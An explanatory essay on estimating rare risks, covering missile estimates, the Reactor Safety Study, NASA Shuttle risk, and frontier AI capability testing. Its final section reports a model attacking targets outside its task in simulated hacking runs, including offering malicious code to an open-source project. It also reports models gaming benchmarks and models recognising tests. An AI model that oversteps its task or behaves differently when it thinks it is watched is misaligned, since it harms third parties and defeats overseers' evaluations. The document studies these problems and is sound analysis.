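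The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep three uranium plants open to make fuel that reactors would need about fifteen years later. At 5% interest, a dollar spent today costs as much as $2.08 spent in fifteen years, so the plan made sense only if enriching uranium would cost at least twice as much by then. Yet the commission kept predicting that electricity, one of the main costs of enrichment, would get cheaper. Schlesinger still expected the commission to get its way.

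He thought a very large part of bias, and the most damaging part, came from people who sincerely believed they were right, so hiring more honest or more capable staff would not cure it. He worried less where biases clashed, because opponents could expose each other's mistakes, but biases often reinforced each other. In the missile estimates, the services challenged each other's numbers, but Kaplan finds that even the CIA's sceptics shared the Air Force's belief in an aggressive Soviet build-up. In August 1960 the lowest estimate for the following year was still twelve times too high.

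Schlesinger expected McNamara's own staff, too, to go easier on proposals they already liked. He repeated a rumour he could not confirm that the Pentagon's research directorate was less strict about whether a technology was ready when it wanted the contract signed. He still gave systems analysis "two and a half cheers", because putting a price on a programme forced its supporters to defend the cost.

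### Enthoven's defence

Enthoven and Smith argued in *How Much Is Enough?* that the services' advocacy had done more harm when nobody analysed it. Before 1961, each service had planned largely for its own kind of war. The Army counted on aircraft to carry its troops overseas, while the Air Force put nuclear bombers first and bought too few transports. Without analysts, a Secretary of Defense could choose between rival advocates or divide the money by custom, but he had little basis for judging who was right. Analysts in his own office might be mistaken too, but they had no service's budget to protect, and they had to show their assumptions so that the services could challenge them.

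The missile and bomber estimates support much of Enthoven and Smith's argument. In August 1960 the Army and Navy expected 50 launchers and the Air Force 200, and averaging the two figures would have given the Secretary a less accurate estimate than accepting the Army's. The CIA's economists, who had no stake in buying aircraft, found an error in the bomber forecast that the Air Force had an interest in missing. But Enthoven and Smith were defending their own work, and an office that answers to the Secretary can be slow to question what the Secretary wants.

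### Independent offices

The government's first remedy was to give the CIA, which had no weapons of its own, a larger role in studying foreign forces. Rules in the 1950s had reserved most military intelligence for the services, but the government changed them after the CIA helped correct the bomber and missile estimates. Stoertz wrote in 1968 that the agencies had been able to count Soviet launchers accurately since 1961. Their forecasts remained poor. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, the projections of the 1960s failed to foresee how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force. Analysts could count existing launchers using satellites, but neither photographs nor independence from the Air Force let them predict how many more the Soviet Union would decide to build.

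The services also supplied the numbers for their own weapons, and a low cost estimate made a programme easier to start. In 1972 the Pentagon created the Cost Analysis Improvement Group to prepare separate cost estimates for major weapons. In 1983 Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees trials under realistic conditions and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

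The testing office had an early success in 1985, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun, after realistic trials showed that it added too little to existing defences to justify its cost. On costs, Jeffrey Drezner and colleagues at RAND found in 1993 that weapons programmes had exceeded their planned costs by about 20% on average since the mid-1960s, with little improvement. This doesn't prove that the cost group failed, since overruns might have been worse without it and officials were free to ignore its figures. The testing office's staffing depends on the Defense Secretary, and in May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered it cut by about half.

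## The Reactor Safety Study, and NASA's opposite choice

The United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, the sort of conflict of interest that worried James Schlesinger. In 1972, when Schlesinger was its chairman, the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to work out how likely a serious reactor accident was. In 1975 his team finished the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor, which estimates how likely and how bad accidents are by breaking them into chains of events with probabilities. Officials presented the results with far more confidence than the calculations supported, but the method was good at finding weak points, and regulators still use it. NASA had tried similar calculations in the 1960s and backed away from them. By the mid-1980s its managers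 were putting the risk of losing a Space Shuttle at about a thousandth of what working engineers thought.

### Why the AEC wanted probabilities

Reactor designers in the 1950s and 1960s listed the accidents that experts considered credible, such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside power, and showed that the plant could withstand each one, but they did not calculate the overall risk. They also relied on defence in depth, which means putting several different barriers between the fuel and the public so that no single failure can cause a disaster.

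This approach gave the AEC no good answer when people asked about an accident that got past every barrier. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in its report WASH-740 that such an accident could kill 3,400 people. The AEC polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). Some experts refused to give any number because doing so would suggest that such a number could exist (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). Opponents of nuclear power quoted the estimated death toll without mentioning the estimated probability.

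A 1965 update raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown. The AEC hired a contractor to estimate the probability of such an accident, and the contractor tried two methods. The first used the short operating record and could show only that a reactor should have a major accident at most once every 500 years, which would allow two a year if the country had 1,000 reactors. The second combined judgement with data on failures and gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year. The AEC's staff thought both methods useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

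Until 1966 the AEC could argue that the containment building, the sealed structure around a reactor, would hold in the radioactivity from even the worst accident. That year its advisers realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later explained that the nuclear establishment then had to argue that a severe accident was possible but too improbable to worry about. To make that case, it needed an estimate of the probability of such an accident.

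In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel asked the AEC for the unpublished update. The AEC refused, but promised him a new study. The AEC's general manager hoped the study would "bury WASH-740". James Ramey, the most influential commissioner, wanted it to compare the risk from reactors with everyday risks such as cars and aircraft. Saul Levine, who ran the project day to day, was more interested in giving regulators a tool for settling technical disputes. Rasmussen warned at the start that the results would lack precision. But in September 1973, with the work unfinished, he told Congress he expected them to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

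### Event trees and fault trees

The team had about 60 people and a budget of about $4 million. It studied two plants in detail, one of each main type of American reactor, and combined two kinds of diagram.

1. An analyst draws an *event tree* by starting from something that goes wrong, such as a broken pipe, and working forwards. At each safety system the tree branches, depending on whether the system works. Each path through the tree is a possible accident.
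2. To find how often a safety system fails, the analyst draws a *fault tree*, which starts from the failure and works backwards to its causes. Causes join at an "or" gate if any one of them is enough, and at an "and" gate if they must all happen together.
3. The analyst fills in the bottom of the fault tree with failure rates for pumps and valves and with the rates at which people make mistakes, then calculates upwards.
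4. Multiplying along each path of the event tree gives the probability of that accident, and adding up the paths that end in melted fuel gives the probability of a core melt.
5. The analyst combines each release of radioactivity with possible weather and numbers of people nearby to estimate deaths and damage. Rasmussen's team calculated 140,000 such combinations.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. The emergency cooling then fails if the electricity fails (10 times in a million), if somebody has left a valve shut (20 in a million), or if two pumps both fail (1 in a million). Adding these gives 31 in a million. Multiplying by the chance of a broken pipe gives about 3 core melts in 100 million years of operation. If the containment building fails early in one melt out of ten, a large radioactive release happens about 3 times in a billion years.

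The method is attractive because it can estimate how likely an event is even if it has never happened. By 1975, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a core melt. Under the usual statistical rule, that record could show with 95% confidence only that melts happened less than about once in 67 reactor-years, so any lower estimate had to come from the trees.

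### The estimates and the comparisons

By the time Rasmussen's team finished, Congress had abolished the AEC because of its conflicting duties and had given the regulatory ones to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), whose document number was WASH-1400, contained these estimates:

| Event | Chance per reactor per year | Chance per year with 100 reactors |
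|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

The core melt figure surprised people inside the AEC. In May 1973 Rasmussen had won the commissioners' approval with a rough estimate of one in a million for a melt that seriously harmed people's health, and many experts assumed that melts of any kind were about that rare. The new figure was fifty times higher. The team also found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which designers had focused on. So the AEC's hopes do not seem to have determined the calculations. The estimated consequences were, however, lower than in WASH-740, because the team expected most core melts to kill nobody outside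 the plant.

The AEC had more influence over the presentation. Wellock traces the executive summary to the comparisons section that Ramey had wanted. The summary estimated that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteor to kill 1,000 people in one accident. It put the annual risk of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion for a person living near a reactor, compared with one in 4,000 for a car crash. It put the error in the nuclear probabilities at a factor of five either way, but mostly used single numbers when comparing them with other dangers.

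The graphs comparing reactors with other dangers also counted only deaths soon after an accident. The team estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would cause 170 fatal cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or about 5,000 deaths if that rate lasted thirty years. The summary gave the cancer figure further on and explained that nobody had comparable data for fires or dam failures, but a reader of only the graphs would have missed most of the deaths from a large accident.

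### Common causes

A fault tree gives a badly wrong estimate if the analyst multiplies the probabilities of failures that are not independent. Two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 demands should both fail once in a million if their failures are independent. But if the same mechanic serviced both wrongly, they may fail together. In a common-cause failure like this, one event disables several safeguards assumed to fail independently.

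Suppose 5% of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops both. Such a cause occurs 0.05 × 1/1,000 of the time, or 50 times in a million. The remaining failures are independent and coincide (0.95 × 1/1,000)² of the time, or about 0.9 times in a million. Both pumps therefore fail about 51 times in a million, roughly fifty times the rate found by simple multiplication. In the earlier example, the chance that emergency cooling fails rises from 31 to 81 in a million. A third pump of the same kind would hardly help, because a cause that stops all three would still occur 50 times in a million.

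The reactor manufacturer General Electric had already gone far wrong with this kind of calculation. In the dispute over whether a reactor might fail to shut down when needed, the company put the chance at less than one in 400 trillion, while outside experts put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called the company's figure "nonsense". A probability that small is plausible only if nothing can disable all the redundant parts together, but in West Germany a manufacturing defect had already disabled a reactor's shutdown relays.

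A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama gave a more alarming example in March 1975, seven months before the final report. Bartel writes that it damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. Builders had broken the rules for separating backup systems' cables, so one fire reached systems that should have failed separately. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves. The only pump still adding water was too small and not meant for the job, but the operators repaired the valves in time.

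Rasmussen's team had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents. It added an appendix calculating that a fire like the one at Browns Ferry had one chance in 300 of melting the core. The operators lost the last four valves because they had used up the compressed air that powered them, but part of the calculation treated this loss as a random event that might well have come sooner. The same formula would give a car that has just used up a tank of petrol in 250 miles about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next tank.

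The team took common causes more seriously than earlier analysts had. Reviewing the draft, the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff (1974) praised this work but wanted it to cover design and manufacturing errors. They also thought the treatment of earthquakes too shallow. The draft put the yearly chance of a quake stronger than the plant's design allowed for at between one in 10,000 and one in a million. For a quake at the limit of the design, it put the chance of a core melt at between one in ten and one in a hundred. Multiplying the two higher figures gives one melt in 100,000 years, a sixth of the draft's total for all causes. The team nevertheless concluded that earthquakes did not add significantly to the risk.

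### The Lewis review

Representative Morris Udall complained in 1977 that the summary gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. It chose critics, defenders and people who had taken no side. They reported their findings in September 1978 in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

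Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study's estimate of core melts was too high or too low. Poor handling of common causes, fires and earthquakes lowered it, while cautious assumptions borrowed from regulation and neglect of people's ability to improvise, which had saved Browns Ferry, raised it. But the reviewers were certain that the study had greatly understated its error bounds, because of thin data, weak treatment of common causes and bad statistics. Lewis also said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had understated the uncertainty.

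The reviewers were harsher about how the work had been checked and presented. The report was so hard to follow that outsiders could not trace a calculation through it, and the team had evaded some good criticisms. The reviewers had some sympathy for the team, since useful comments had arrived in "a sea of others" from people with no expertise. They also called the executive summary a poor description of the report.

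The reviewers still judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human errors were important, and the reviewers complained that the NRC had hardly changed its research or rules in response. One of the seven, Frank von Hippel of Princeton, doubted that the method could ever give much confidence that core melts were far rarer than experience alone could show.

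### Relative and absolute values

In January 1979, the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, reported to Congress that the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of the summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC told its staff to send out the study only with the Lewis review. Anyone comparing reactors with other dangers now had to state how uncertain the nuclear figures were.

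The most useful instruction covered how staff could use the numbers. They could use them to compare designs or rank accidents by importance if the cases were similar enough. They could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision, and they could estimate a system's absolute chance of failing only where they had adequate data.

This rule works because an error that affects both sides of a comparison tends to cancel. Suppose analysts expect 2 core melts in 100,000 years from design A and 6 from design B. If valve failures dominate both results and the analysts set the valve failure rate three times too low, the true figures are about 6 and 18, and A is still three times safer. But if A relies on three identical pumps and B on two pumps of different makes, an overlooked cause of failure common to identical pumps might raise only A's figure and reverse the ranking.

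The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Use of WASH-1400 by NRC Staff* (1978) records a dispute, a month before the statement, over whether even relative comparisons were safe. Commissioner John Ahearne understood Lewis to have said that the uncertainties ruled out relative uses too. A staff member answered that colleagues read the review differently. The final rule permitted comparisons but required staff to take the reviewers' criticisms into account.

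### The industry's reply and Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry thought the study's probabilities were too high. A report for EPRI, the American power companies' research institute, accepted most of the Lewis review and agreed that the error range was much too narrow. But it argued that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than 4 times too low. Applied to the headline figure, this would put the chance of a core melt at about one in 240,000 per reactor per year, with a worst case of about one in 5,000.

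The power companies had an interest in that conclusion, but the AEC's regulatory staff, who did not, had also thought the draft's core melt figure substantially too high. The team had made the cautious assumptions that EPRI pointed to, but these did not necessarily outweigh what it had left out.

On 28 March 1979, two months after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps that normally supplied its cooling system stopped, and a maintenance error had disabled the backups. A relief valve opened to release pressure but then stuck open, while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped for hours. Operators misunderstood their instruments and shut off pumps they needed. Little radiation reached the public, because the containment building held.

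Rasmussen's team had not predicted this sequence, and had studied a plant of a different design. But it had identified small leaks and operator error as major sources of risk when most safety work was about large pipes. It had also expected most core melts to do little harm outside the plant. *The Reactor Safety Study*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history of the method, credits the Three Mile Island accident with saving risk assessment, because the commissions that investigated the accident called for more of it.

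The accident was evidence against the study's numbers. American commercial reactors had by then run for very roughly 400 reactor-years. At the study's rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one by then was about 2%. At EPRI's rate of one per 240,000, it was below 0.2%. One accident is not enough to establish a rate, but it makes EPRI's claim much harder to believe. Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis review, later judged the study's frequencies "more or less right". That may be true of later reactors, which operators and regulators improved after the accident.

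### Later safeguards

After Three Mile Island, regulators began to check the calculations against near misses. The NRC searched 19,400 reports of incidents from 1969 to 1979 and found 52 with a significant risk of damaging a core, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. Three Mile Island ranked first and Browns Ferry second. Near misses are much more common than meltdowns, so they can reveal a badly wrong estimate sooner.

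Other researchers worked on the risks Rasmussen's team had treated poorly, including fires, earthquakes and human error. Some of the team's warnings took a long time to have an effect. The team identified a total loss of electricity as an important danger in 1975, but the NRC did not make a rule about it until 1988.

NUREG-1150, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's replacement for the study, covered five plants and was reviewed much more extensively. The commission published a draft in 1987 and substantially changed both the analysis and the text after criticism. Two separate panels reviewed a second draft in 1989, and the final version came out in December 1990. NUREG-1150 gave the chance of core damage as a probability distribution because, as the commission explained, nobody can calculate it with absolute certainty. The results were similar to Rasmussen's but somewhat more favourable.

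Review also became part of routine regulation. In 1992 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission brought in outside experts after its advisory committee raised concerns about how staff were using risk assessments in decisions. A 2004 guide set out how to judge, partly through peer review, whether a plant's risk assessment is good enough for a regulator to rely on. The commission later drafted separate guidance on handling uncertainties in these assessments.

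The most important safeguard may be that the NRC never let risk estimates replace defence in depth, so the plant's barriers are still there if the analysts have missed something. In the 1960s General Electric had proposed very reliable emergency cooling in exchange for a less demanding containment building. Clifford Beck, an AEC adviser, objected that the company undervalued lines of defence that "differ in nature and in objective". Such defences are less likely to fail from a common cause. A fire might stop every cooling pump, but it is much less likely to break a concrete building as well. In a 1995 policy statement the NRC called for wider use of risk assessment, but as a complement to the older rules and to defence in depth.

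Even different kinds of barriers can fail from the same cause if it is large enough. At Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, emergency power came on after an earthquake, but the tsunami that followed disabled it and three reactor cores melted.

### NASA's choice

Rasmussen's team had taken its methods partly from the aerospace industry. NASA had adopted fault trees in the 1960s, but the results were so uncertain that it began to move away from the method around the time the nuclear industry took it up. Critics of nuclear power cited this against Rasmussen.

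NASA defended its choice in a 1985 safety document for a Space Shuttle mission that would carry plutonium. Unmanned rockets had a record of failures that could be used to calculate a rate, but NASA officials argued that crewed flight had been so successful that it called for "engineering judgment" instead. The argument had some merit, since a risk of one in 100,000 is far too small to measure from flight records, and the Lewis review had just shown how unreliable a calculation could be in place of a measurement.

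In January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated, asked people how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle. His appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, gives answers ranging from about one in 100, mostly from working engineers, to one in 100,000, from management. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

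The estimates for the main engines alone were just as far apart.

| Source of the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made his own rough estimate. The engines had run for 250,000 seconds, with about 16 serious failures, 13 of them in the first half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one new kind of failure in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so that is one failure in 500 engine flights. This doesn't count known problems or the other two engines on each mission. The estimate depends heavily on a guess about the future, but Feynman stated the guess, so anyone who disagrees with it can substitute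 their own.

Estimating the risk from the solid-fuel boosters, one of which had destroyed *Challenger*, took even less theory. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid rocket flights had failed, or about one in 24. Feynman thought one in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate a little below one in 100. Even then, because each Shuttle had two boosters, the risk per flight would be close to one in 50.

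NASA's managers had a number, but it rested on no calculation, so nobody could check it for mistakes. The engineers disagreed with it, so it did not come from engineering judgement either. Feynman suggested that the managers either wanted to reassure the government to keep their funding, or sincerely believed the figure because they were out of touch with their own staff. The AEC had a similar motive to reassure, but it had to publish its fault trees, and outside reviewers found the errors in them.

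Judgement also shifted as the flights went on. On earlier missions, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, which the designers had never intended. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the design has already failed. Officials also took each safe landing as evidence that the next flight would be safe, although they did not understand why the damage varied.

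He found much better practice in the Shuttle's software development. A separate team tested each new version the way a hostile customer would, and treated any error it found at that stage as serious. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests because the tests so seldom found errors.

The Shuttle flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, or about one in 68. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been around one in a million. With the engineers' figure of one in 100, it would have been about 39%.

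Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early years. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts used a full probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the risk of loss per flight at each stage. They put it at roughly one in 10 for the early flights and one in 90 for the last ones. NASA lost one shuttle in its first 25 flights. If the risk on each had been one in 10, the chance of losing no more than one would have been only about 27%.

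The analysts could draw on thirty years of experience, including two accidents that had revealed some of the largest dangers. A risk assessment from 1981 would have missed some of these dangers and probably underestimated the risk, as studies of new machines tend to. But Ullian used records that existed before *Challenger* flew, and his estimate of the risk from the boosters alone was well over a thousand times what managers claimed for the whole Shuttle.

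## Capability tests and thresholds for frontier AI

Louis Ullian could estimate the risk from the Space Shuttle's boosters because nearly 2,900 solid rockets had already flown. AI developers have no such record for the disasters they most want to prevent. Instead, they test each new model for abilities that could lead to such a disaster, and they decide in advance which levels of ability call for stronger safeguards. In 2026 this process led OpenAI to delay a model and restrict access to its most dangerous skills. But a test score can be a poor measure of the danger for several reasons. One is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem that had no equivalent in Vietnam or at a nuclear plant.

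### How three companies act on test results

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version came out in April 2025, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

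Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines a "critical capability level" as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route. To leave a margin, the company also sets an alert threshold for each level, which is meant to go off before a model reaches that level. Experts then judge how close the model is. If it is close, the company draws up a plan that usually adds safeguards. A model that reaches the level needs a safety case before release. If the model is still far away, the company may move the alert threshold. This is sensible when the original threshold was too cautious, but it would also be convenient for a company in a hurry.

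Google DeepMind may also consider other companies' models. If a rival has already released a similar model with weak safeguards, one more release may add little risk. Google DeepMind acknowledges in the framework that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the latest version an improvement but criticised its reliance on internal judgement.

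Anthropic relies on judgement more openly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since July, defines four thresholds but does not specify which tests decide whether a model has crossed them. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A developer whose model crosses it should make a "strong argument" that neither users nor anyone who steals the model will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and its chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. The company recommends the strictest safeguards for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them if other developers do not.

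### One threshold from definition to safeguard

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it has either of two abilities. The first is to find, without human help, previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks of every severity. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

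On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. Without waiting for a firm finding, it tightened the isolation of its test environments, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new rules, and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent, including during training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), such monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used for the work it covers.

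The first major test was ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the code and a description, and tries to build an attack. It earns credit for up to 16 intermediate steps and full credit if the attack can run arbitrary code. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning effort.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, explains that the company doubted this score because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it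 found two flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts then tried Astra on harder targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary account into one with full control. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical.

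That conclusion still required a judgement, because no score settled it. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI describes two successes, against a browser and an operating system. It seems reasonable to expect similar results elsewhere, since browsers and operating systems usually have better defences than most software.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with added safeguards. It had trained the model to refuse more hacking requests. On prompts designed to get round its refusals, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. Because the model didn't refuse the rest, separate systems also check requests and can stop a task. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work.

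### When the tests stopped giving clear answers

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI had already retired two hacking tests for the High threshold because they were saturated. The first model to be called Critical scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the replacements. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed some level, but not by how much.

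The biology tests had a similar problem. OpenAI uses four of them to judge whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat, and compares the model with human experts. Because it trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, it also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct.

| Test | Expert level used as threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
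|---|---|---|---|
| Virology laboratory problems | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, but the third result depends on how its refusals are counted. The figures correspond to about 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers out of 60. To pass, the model would have had to know at least 10 of the 16 answers it withheld. It probably knew that many, since it got 38 of the other 44 questions (86%) right, unless it refused mostly the hardest ones. OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution, and is considering retiring the last two tests because they may be saturated.

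For the Critical level in biology, which covers capabilities such as designing a new pathogen, OpenAI replaced two tests with three new ones based on unpublished experiments. Astra scored below the threshold on all three. The company wrote that the thresholds were difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Scores below the thresholds provide some reassurance, but nobody has shown that the thresholds mark where the danger begins.

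Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed one of its thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for its most capable models. Two weeks later it published a rewritten policy, which asks for arguments about safety where the old one relied on fixed levels.

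There is a good case for this change, because a company that must follow a test chosen two years earlier can end up relying on a number that has become meaningless. But outsiders can check whether a company kept to a fixed number more easily than they can judge whether an argument is strong enough. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind now also check whether AI research has actually accelerated. Anthropic's threshold is crossed if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that likely include automation. One of Google DeepMind's levels applies once a model "has been used to accelerate AI development". Checking for the outcome directly avoids the weakness of a proxy, but it may give no warning, because the acceleration has to begin before anyone can observe it.

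In these cases the companies have handled uncertainty better than the war planners who left out fire damage. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached a dangerous capability level, and it acted on that possibility.

### Weak proxies and training to the test

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. It is often weakest for the most serious dangers, since nobody can safely test whether a model can help start a pandemic. In one of OpenAI's new biology tests, a model has to predict how viruses that infect bacteria will mutate over 30 days. OpenAI acknowledges that the task is not directly relevant to a threat to people, but thinks it requires related understanding. In a retired test, models had to design DNA that certain proteins would bind to, and another computer model scored the designs. A high score might have meant only that the designs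 exploited the scoring model's mistakes.

Testing models on ordinary work can show how far benchmark scores mislead, because people can judge the results directly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. It also gives models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it expects of its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met that standard. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points lower than Fable.

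The gap might be different at another employer, since these tasks reflect one research group's work. But the index alone would have given no reason to examine one of the two models more closely than the other. Combining scores can also hide differences within the index, much as averaging did in the hamlet grades. An earlier comparison, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software.

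*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons for such gaps. Benchmarks often compare new models with old ones instead of with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to the benchmark. The last is a case of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. A benchmark score may likewise predict an ability well until developers train for the benchmark.

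This can happen without anyone intending it. In a retired protein test, models had to identify which of five candidates would bind to a target. OpenAI had not told them that only one would, but some versions inferred it from a label in the test software containing "single_true". Picking one candidate at random would then be right 20% of the time, not far below the 30% threshold OpenAI had set. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, longer answers tend to score higher because they satisfy more of the marking criteria. OpenAI corrects for length, which lowers Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7.

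Scores can also understate what a model can do. A hostile user may spend months finding better prompts or tools than the testers tried, so OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on Astra's abilities. In a 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best.

### Models that recognise a test

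Current models write out much of their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the task looks like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It matters most for tests of conduct, such as whether a model lies or breaks rules, because good behaviour in a recognised test may not carry over to real use.

OpenAI tried to reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by using real work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last step of each conversation, and had the models Astra and Sol each produce a new one. Another AI system simulated the responses of the software tools. Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. In the original conversations, which came from several models, the rate was 0.76%.

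Artificial tests produce higher rates of evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days to examine Astra in six invented settings. At the highest reasoning effort, 50.6% of Astra's samples showed evaluation awareness. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence for or against the model being well behaved.

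Recognising a test does not always lead to better behaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking problems in a simulation where the internet seemed to be available by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside its task, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the setting might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacked only because it had identified the targets as fake, the result is much weaker evidence about real use. But according to OpenAI's system card, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions. The institute had also based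 its simulation on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects.

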